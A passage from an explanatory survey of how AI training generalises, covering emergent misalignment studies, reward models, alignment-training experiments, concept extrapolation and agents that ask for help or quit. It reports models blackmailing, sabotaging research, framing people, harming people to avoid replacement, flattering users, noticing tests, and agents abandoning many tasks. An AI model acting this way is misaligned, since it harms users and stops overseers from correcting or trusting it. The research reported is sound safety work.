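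The effect is difficult to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that published rates depend on a handful of questions, the model used as judge and the threshold the researchers set. The rates may also include answers that are merely incompetent. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear. It excludes any item on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, because a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, is expected to give more of it.

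They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong. An overall rate can therefore hide a particular kind of harm, as the X-ray network's overall score hid its worse performance on patients without drains. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

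### Why does it spread?

One popular explanation is that the original model can already write as many different characters, including villains, and fine-tuning strengthens one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers experimental evidence for this. It reports a small set of directions in the model's internal numerical values that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common, and that existed before any fine-tuning.

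| What the researchers did | Rate of broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Removed these directions from the internal values during fine-tuning | 0.0%, down from 27.7% |
| Added them to a model that had no harmful fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |
| Removed them from the updates to the model's parameters instead | 26.6%, almost no change |

They also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. Variety helped the model learn the general rule, as it did in the experiments with instructions, but here the rule was harmful.

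In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model changes character. They tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from public chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's internal values and the average of those values on the fine-tuning prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such relation (−0.07). The misbehaviour therefore fades with distance from the training data, as expected from ordinary generalisation.

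The format of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, so that a question about donating blood became a request to complete a function. They did the reverse with insecure code, rewriting it as advice. The advice versions did more damage, and the drop from advice to code averaged 52.5%. This result fits the distance explanation, because most of the test questions are closer to requests for advice than to programming.

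Their evidence against a change of character is that models told to play an evil character behaved badly at every distance, with no trend. They also compared the internal directions associated with misbehaviour across fine-tuned models. In one model family, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more.

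Both explanations may be partly right. Distance predicts where the harmful answers appear, and the persona experiments show that blocking something inside the model prevents them. A villainous character that fine-tuning ties mainly to advice-like conversations would produce both results. The unrelated directions count against a single character explaining every dataset. The −0.73 figure should also be treated with some caution, since Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 to show the trend, and individual answers are harder to predict than averages. Their automated judge agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.6).

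The two sides agree that the original model largely determines how the lesson generalizes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a run that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage.

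### One score for people who disagree

Training that is too broad causes problems when developers teach a model which answers people prefer. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores, using the same formula that ranked objects in Brown and Young's mazes. In the mazes, each agent had its own scores, but a reward model normally gives each answer one score for everybody.

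In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell analysed what happens when people differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging or which instructions the judge received. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative.

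In an invented example, half of the people who ask about a drug are doctors, who want a technical answer, and half are patients, who want a plain one. Two other answers are possible: one that mixes the two styles and a vague one that says little. The table shows how much each answer is worth to each group, and what a reward model learns if it is trained on every pair of answers equally often.

| Answer | Worth to doctors | Worth to patients | Average worth | Comparisons won | Learned score |
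|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Vague | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% | −0.53 |

The mixed answer gets the highest score, although it is nobody's first choice. It wins because everyone prefers it to the vague answer, while the technical and plain answers each lose half of their comparisons. Giving everybody the technical answer would be better on average, but the comparisons can't show this because they record only which answer a person preferred, not by how much.

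Collecting more comparisons from the same people would only make the estimates of these scores more precise. The scores also depend on which answers are in the data. Without the vague answer, the other three would tie. This way of scoring also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the doctors pretended to like the vague answer better than the mixed one, the mixed answer would lose its lead and all four would tie.

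This is the problem of the robot that pushes light and heavy boxes with the same force. As with the robot, the best remedy is to let the model find out who it is talking to. A model that gave each group its own favourite would be worth 1 to everyone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest repair, in which the reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or that they judged by different standards. They tried it on data that pooled judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Choosing answers by the low end of the range made a chatbot less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training. In the drug example, though, this method would still choose the mixed answer, since its worst-case score is 0.3 and the technical answer's is 0. Developers can use the range to detect that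 a distinction is missing, but they still have to supply it.

### The proposal to broaden alignment training

If safety training on chats doesn't carry over to agents, the obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of situation. Seth Herd argued for this in January 2026 in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. "Alignment" here means that a model behaves as people intend and keeps doing so in new circumstances. Herd wants developers to train on more kinds of decision, including the high-stakes ones that people worry about. For instance, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or the model might realise that it could steer the people around it towards a world they would like better. Herd also wants developers to vary the context of each decision, such as its length, its details and whether the model can reason before it acts.

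Most training would still cover ordinary use, so Herd expects the extra burden to be small. But Herd also thinks the added training could backfire. Suppose developers train a model to seek power ruthlessly and to reason well, then add training in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A model that reasons well might decide that it had been mistaken about its goals.

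One commenter objected that Anthropic had apparently already tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired, called this bad news for alignment in general, and suggested that the examples had been too few and too alike. Another commenter worried that any situation strange enough to test generalisation would look fake to the model, which would then behave well only because it suspected a test.

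Another objection was that if developers had a program that could generate new situations and the right action in each, they could use it to make the decisions, and if it could generate only obvious examples, training on them wouldn't achieve much. Herd replied that training is still more efficient than running such a program each time, and that it builds the behaviour into the model's parameters, where a clever model can't ignore it as easily as a written instruction.

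The hardest question was what "broader" means for text, and Herd conceded that nobody has a good answer. Researchers can vary the angle of a photograph or the mass of a robot's leg, but nobody knows how to list the ways conversations vary. There are also so many possible conversations that covering even slightly more of them might spread the examples very thinly. A model might have separate internal categories for honesty in general and for honesty when someone can check, and training on honest answers could strengthen only the second. Herd therefore came to favour a simple target, such as following instructions, over a precise balance of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

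There is also a general argument that good behaviour carries over to new situations less well than skill. Almost any task teaches some skill, even a badly built one. A model that works around a bug in a coding exercise still gets practice at programming, but a grader that rewards flattery doesn't teach honesty. An agent also tends to discover its mistakes of skill later. If it confuses inches with centimetres, it finds that the parts don't fit and can correct itself. But an agent that has learned to flatter people gets no such signal, because flattery works, so whether it tries to change depends on what it already values.

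Herd mentions the opposing view that values can carry over further than skills, because people can apply their existing values as soon as they understand a new situation. Herd thinks this is true of some people in some situations. The pessimistic argument is convincing for models left to correct themselves, but it doesn't establish how much developers can achieve by deliberately training for good behaviour. Laboratories have since published evidence on that.

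### What laboratories have found

Kutasov and colleagues confirm the commenters' suspicion that Sonnet 4.5's training included artificial scenarios much like the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The experiments compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

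| Added training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives careful advice | about 1% |

The chats contained no tools and put the user, not the model, in the difficult position, so they were much less like the tests. They also needed only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach a rate of about 1%. The scenarios with reasoning reached that rate only after the researchers increased them from about 30 million tokens to about 85 million. Quality mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

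These results support only part of Herd's proposal. Training directly on the dangerous decisions helped little when the examples showed only the right action, while training on something quite different helped a lot when the examples gave good reasons. In another experiment, the researchers broadened only the context. They added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises and varied the developer's instructions more, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful, the model improved somewhat faster on the tests, presumably because the presence of tools no longer marked situations where the safety training didn't apply.

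Reasons may help because examples alone don't determine which rule is intended. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a small language model. They first trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

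The same method worked on a more serious problem, in tests where an agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. The researchers wrote documents explaining how a model should regard its own replacement, and followed them with simple one-question chats. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Using only the documents or only the chats worked much less well. But one of the models did about as well without the documents, given enough chats that included written reasoning.

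OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) also found that training on documents alone had limited effect. The company trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on the same number about AI systems that choose to behave badly. Both copies then went through extensive reasoning training, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic chats, their scores were mostly about the same. On agentic tasks, neither differed from a copy trained without such documents. The effect weakened as the tests became less similar to the training data, much as the effect of harmful fine-tuning does in Li and Dai's results.

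In June, OpenAI reported a more encouraging result in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The training included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating, the model did better than a comparison model given the same amount of training. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other domains, and training without any health or science conversations improved behaviour in health. Good behaviour can therefore spread from narrow data too. These results don't show that it spreads as easily as bad behaviour, because the studies of good and bad behaviour used different data, training methods and tests.

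A laboratory can most easily confirm such improvements for failures it already knows how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery, that already had public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

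## What can a system do when its categories stop fitting?

Regret-based training works only on levels that designers can generate, and last-layer retraining needs examples from the neglected group. Neither helps with a situation nobody foresaw. In such a situation, a deployed system has to use its existing categories, revise them, or get help.

### Concepts as bundles of features

Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine that a police AI trained with that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The definition worked until medicine broke the correlation between a stopped heart and the other things people meant by death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics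 refers to a bundle of correlated features, and that the word stops fitting when those features no longer occur together.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had developed the idea in earlier forum posts. It comes with four terms:

- **Model splintering** happens when the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in the move to another model.
- **Value splintering** happens when this makes a reward function, goal or preference invalid.
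- **Concept extrapolation** means extending a concept from one model to another while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.
- **Value extrapolation** is concept extrapolation applied to a value, reward or goal.

Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour has since divided into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, a code of conduct, vengeance and several other things. People in a culture of honour would have felt it was one well-defined thing, but a machine following that instruction today would have to choose among them.

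Splintering, the division of one category into several, applies to both failures. Training was too narrow to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, and the difference appeared only when the coin was moved. The label "collapsed lung" covered both treated and untreated patients, and researchers had to divide it before they could see which patients the network missed.

### How a reward becomes ambiguous

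Armstrong's post *technical model refinement formalism* defines a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. E contains the situations in which the model holds, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. For an ideal gas, F contains the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q is the law that connects the four features.

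A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same situations as the old one and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. The van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law by adding a feature that differs from gas to gas, the volume the molecules take up. The situation "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" then divides into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. A function q maps each detailed situation e* back to the coarse one by dropping the extra feature, much as a state abstraction does.

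A reward R defined on the old model needs a counterpart R* on the new one, and the two have to agree wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

This leaves R* open everywhere else. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a factory that makes red, smooth cubes and blue, furred eggs. In a slightly simplified version, it arises as follows:

1. The first model has only one feature, colour, and the reward is the number of red objects. With three cubes and five eggs, the reward is 3.
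2. The system adds texture and shape to its model. Counting red objects, smooth objects or cubes now gives 3 in each case, and so does any mixture a × red + b × smooth + c × cube whose weights add up to 1. The extra features have done no harm so far.
3. A red, furred cube arrives. The three counts are now 4, 3 and 4, so the mixture gives 4 − b, and nothing in the original reward determines b.

Armstrong defines a reward as splintered if it has no natural extension to the new model or has several that differ noticeably. The word "natural" excludes rules such as "count red objects, except the ninth", which also fit the old data. Without it, every reward would splinter as soon as anything new appeared. Armstrong admits that "natural" and "noticeably" are loose terms. A commenter added that the right extension is sometimes unnatural. For example, if a factory displays one cube and one egg for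 visitors, a sorting robot should leave those two alone.

A system that revises its model in small steps can also miss the ambiguity. Suppose it moves from the training room to the whole factory while it still registers only colour. It then has only one natural way to extend "count red objects". When it later starts to register shape, it keeps its rule about red objects. Only a comparison with the training room, where everything red was also a cube, would reveal that the rule might have been about cubes. Armstrong therefore wants systems to check each new model against the original training environment rather than the previous model.

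### Black cats and white dogs

A commenter under the original post objected to treating splintering as the same problem as leaving the training distribution. If a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour, it will mislabel white cats and black dogs. It is then out-of-distribution, but its features and probabilities have not changed. The commenter argued that splintering, unlike leaving the distribution, is something a learning system does to itself.

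Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons about one situation may apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can keep a system from leaving its distribution by controlling its surroundings or having it detect when they change, but they have to change how it learns to prevent dangerous revisions of its model. Both agreed that remedies such as switching the system off may be much the same once either problem has occurred. Armstrong was mainly interested in what an agent could do for itself at that point, preferably without anyone switching it off.

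The commenter is right that these are different events, and either can occur alone. When a system learns that gases differ, its reward may become ambiguous even though nothing in the world has changed. (The 2023 primer applies the term "model splintering" to changes in the environment itself, which blurs the distinction further.) Armstrong's reply works for a system that can compare its old model with a finer one, but the cat classifier has no finer model. A person can see that "cat" and "black" no longer coincide, but the classifier represents only colour, so it cannot tell from its features that there is an ambiguity to resolve.

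### Several extrapolations at once

If training leaves two rules open, a system could learn both and decide between them later. Armstrong's example is a superintelligence trained on videos of happy people. Its reward might be to make people happy, R₁, or to make videos of happy people, R₂. If it at least generates both candidates, it can ask which one is right. Or it can hedge by maximising

log R₁ + log R₂

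Suppose each reward equals the effort spent on it, and the system has ten units of effort. The sum is then largest when the system spends five units on each, and it falls without limit as either share approaches zero. The system wastes half its effort, but people get some of what they wanted whichever candidate was right. In CoinRun, this hedge would mean picking up the coin on the way to the wall.

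*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turns the first option into a training method for classifiers. The method requires labelled training pictures and some unlabelled pictures from the new setting. A single network has two or more output layers, or heads, which share the features below them. Training teaches every head to classify the labelled pictures correctly, and also pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence.

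Training two heads to give independent answers works better than training them only to disagree. Suppose the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled pictures show all four combinations equally often. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background then agree on half of the unlabelled pictures, and neither head's answer helps to predict the other's. If training rewarded only disagreement, the second head could use the same feature as the first and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture. The method minimises the mutual information between the two heads' answers, which is zero for the animal and background heads and one bit for heads that always disagree, as high as for two identical heads.

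A person then labels a few of the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the most correct answers is kept. One picture of a cow in the desert could be enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at which part of a picture each head relies on. For pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task could pick the right head.

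The method worked well in tests where the shortcut always held in the training data. When Lee and colleagues removed every bird on a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training set, their method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two separately trained networks, with the better one chosen in the same way, reached 36.0% because both had learned much the same rule. The method also did better with four labelled pictures from the new setting than last-layer retraining did with 128. On tumour images from a new hospital, it scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. It did less well on the ordinary CelebA task, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1%, but only when the researchers tuned it with group labels.

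This approach needs unlabelled pictures that contain the unfamiliar combination. If none shows a cow on sand, the heads have no picture on which to give different answers. Developers therefore need a sample of the new setting in advance, though they don't have to know what is new in it.

The method addresses narrow training but not coarse categories. Lee and colleagues cite the chest drains as a motivating case, and two heads might well separate the drain from the lung. But if poodles and terriers are both labeled "dog" in training, every head that fits the data must label both "dog". The heads agree on every poodle and terrier, so the method never prompts anyone to check whether the two need different treatment.

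It is also easier to ask people about pictures than about abstract ideas. One reader of Armstrong's posts was fairly optimistic about detecting when two concepts inside an advanced AI diverge, but did not know how to write code that would ask a person about the difference. A classifier can show someone the disputed photographs, but a system has nothing comparable to show when both of its candidate concepts are too complicated for people to understand.

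### Asking for help

Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research programme based on the idea that a system should recognise when its training has not prepared it for a situation, then ask for help or act cautiously. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop may later find a vase there. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Designers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything, and new things keep appearing after training ends. Constant human supervision would settle such questions, but it becomes impractical with many systems, and people may be too slow to check each action. Plaut therefore wants the system to decide when it needs supervision.

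CoinRun is a hard test of this idea. Trinh and colleagues had trouble finding a good signal for when the agent should call the expert, as its failure to register the coin would suggest. They tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move. With each one, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, but fewer than when it called the expert at random moments. A standard anomaly detector applied to the agent's internal features only matched random calls. When applied to the raw screen images, it barely improved on the uncertainty measures, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels.

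In a later version of the experiment, which Plaut summarises, the expert kept control for the rest of the level after the first call. One of the two best methods called for help when the agent's most probable move had a low probability. The other called with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. This might work because the calls come mostly in long levels, which in CoinRun are often those where the agent has already run past the coin. With a probability of 1%, for example, the agent has called for help in 39% of levels by step 50 and in 87% by step 200. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the expert.

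Plaut points out that the fixed-probability method succeeds only because reaching the wall without the coin does no harm. If touching the wall killed the agent, help would come too late. Plaut also suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers developed the detectors to find.

Coarse categories pose a more general problem for detectors. If a system maps a new situation to the same internal state as a familiar one, a detector that reads only that state must give both the same score. A detector would find nothing unfamiliar in the forager's poisonous mushrooms or in a change in the mix of patients. The forager could notice the change from its falling rewards, but only after eating some of the mushrooms.

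### Language models that stop

Language models represent far more distinctions than a CoinRun agent does, so they may be better able to notice a doubtful case. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and compared the probability each model gave its chosen answer with whether that answer was right. In models fine-tuned for chat, these probabilities were badly calibrated. For example, answers given 90% probability were not right 90% of the time. Correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models, and that difference is enough for deciding when to ask. If a model gave every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, its probabilities would be misleading, but a threshold of 0.85 would still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

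*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested models on actions rather than questions, giving 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent might let in the wrong person. Each model did the tasks with its ordinary instructions, with an added sentence saying it could quit, and with a list of situations in which it must quit, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

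The optional version raised average safety by 0.17 and the list raised it by 0.40, while average helpfulness fell by at most 0.03. Results differed greatly between models. The table compares ordinary instructions with the list.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
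| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three-quarters of its tasks yet stayed almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues take this to mean that it mostly quit tasks it would have got wrong anyway. That is likely, because an adversarial program set up each scenario to provoke a mistake. The results are therefore little guide to how often such a model would quit ordinary tasks. Plaut acknowledges that the instructions to quit also told the models to be careful, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. All 12 models are also well behind the current ones.

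Even so, this is the one experiment here in which systems caught cases where a category was too coarse. "Alice Smith" may refer to several people, and a model can stop because it already knows that people can share a name. This ability comes from a finer category the model learned in earlier training, so it would not help with a distinction the model lacks.

### What the guarantees assume

Most theories of learning let the agent try everything, which doesn't work if some mistakes are permanent. For example, an agent might have two buttons, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to no reward forever. It can't find out which is which without pressing one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result unless the agent gets information from somewhere else.

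*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut and others, describes an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent works out which action an ordinary learning method would take, then searches its records for the most similar state paired with that action. If the distance between the two states is below a threshold ε, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Lowering ε reduces the risk but leads to more questions. Under certain conditions, both the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the questions grew like the square root of the number of steps, for instance, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

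With Sarah Liaw, Plaut also proved a result for agents that have no mentor but can always abstain for zero reward. The result assumes that acting is worthwhile in fully familiar situations and that the reward changes gradually with distance from them. In an invented example, the reward is 1 in a familiar situation and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance. Acting is then safe up to a distance of 0.5, and at 0.6 the loss is at most 0.2. The agent can try acting a few times just outside the safe zone, where any loss is small, and it abstains where a single mistake could be ruinous.

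Both proofs assume that similar situations have similar consequences. Plaut illustrates how this can fail with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry nearly the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would wrongly apply what it knew about one to the other. A better measure of similarity would place the two spots far apart.

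This condition excludes cases where coarse categories cause harm. If an edible and a poisonous mushroom look the same to the agent, the distance between them is zero, even though only one is safe to eat. Once a mentor has approved the edible one, the agent won't ask about the poisonous one, whatever the value of ε. The theorems therefore cover narrow training, where danger increases with distance from what the agent knows. They apply to coarse categories only if someone supplies a measure of similarity that already makes the missing distinction. Plaut leaves open whether existing detectors of unfamiliar situations compute anything like a suitable measure.

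### Widening training only as far as necessary

Engineers can also use a detector to check whether a system needs more training before they deploy it. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for robots. The method trains a policy together with several critics, the networks that estimate future reward. The critics learn accurate estimates on simulated data from the current range of conditions. On data from a slightly wider range, an extra term in training pushes their estimates away from the usual targets, so that the estimates differ from one another. Engineers then run the critics on a small set of recordings from the real setting. If the estimates differ too much, the engineers widen the range, retrain and check again instead of deploying the policy.

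The researchers tried this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of the real robot under a safe default controller. A policy trained in simulation with up to ±1 kg of added mass walked stably in simulation, but its critics' estimates differed too much on the recordings. After the researchers widened the range to ±3 kg and trained for another 1,000 steps, the policy passed this check. They widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The robot then completed every one-minute trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, including those with a 3 kg load.

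The simulator's default range is −5 to 5 kg, so the loop stopped well short of it. Danesh and colleagues say that stopping early speeds up training and avoids excessive caution. The loop is a sensible way to avoid the problem of the humanoid trained on too wide a range, because it uses a measurement rather than a guess to determine when to stop widening. The successful trials alone don't show that a policy trained on the default range would have walked worse.

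The loop varies only one property at a time and needs recordings that represent the real setting well. If the critics still disagree after repeated widening, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping, since the engineers may be varying the wrong property or using poor recordings. For example, the simulation might vary only a robot's mass when the real robot has springy joints.

The loop handles narrow training directly and guards against one cause of overly broad training, but it can't detect when a policy is already a compromise. The box-pushing robot has trained on both light and heavy boxes, so its critics could all give the same, correct estimate of its penalty. The loop would then not flag a problem if the robot were deployed in a warehouse with only light boxes.

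### When people have no answer either

In the examples so far, a mentor, a person labelling pictures or an engineer knew the right answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes cases where people's own concepts split. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce fluent explanations that don't match how they reached their answers, "transparent" might mean that an explanation is clear or that it is faithful. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if raters still use the word in the old sense, because they will give top ratings to a clear but false explanation. Once people notice the difference, they can rate clarity and faithfulness separately, as long as they have some way to check faithfulness.

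Other cases are harder because people have not yet formed a view. Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained on examples of good and bad business decisions to maximise a company's share price. It develops semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholders' meeting. The AI has planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. This leaves the shareholders with the only such bears in existence, which bring them prestige, listen sympathetically and manage their social media very well.

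Two concepts have splintered here. "Value to shareholders" no longer means the share price, which has gone to zero, but someone could at least try to estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare the two. It is harder to judge whether making the bears was acceptable. Armstrong wants more thought and more information, for example about whether the bears can suffer, and could imagine deciding either way. A person's judgment may depend on whether the bears first remind them of pets or of servants.

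Asking for help works badly in such a case. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't spelled out, where asking more questions helps, from preferences that aren't yet determined, where asking more questions isn't enough. Armstrong proposes that an AI learn to extend values as people do, because people who face a strange case rarely reach a disastrous conclusion. But if their conclusions depend on the first analogy they hear, learning from people doesn't single out one answer, and a system can influence the reply by how it words the question.

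Armstrong also suggests avoiding the question by keeping the world within situations where existing values still give clear answers. The AI executive could choose not to make the bears. Even that policy requires judgement, because ordinary decisions have strange side effects too. In Armstrong's example, the cheapest way to run the company might involve hiring someone who would spend the salary on making the same bears at home. The AI would have to decide whether preventing that is worth the cost of hiring someone else.
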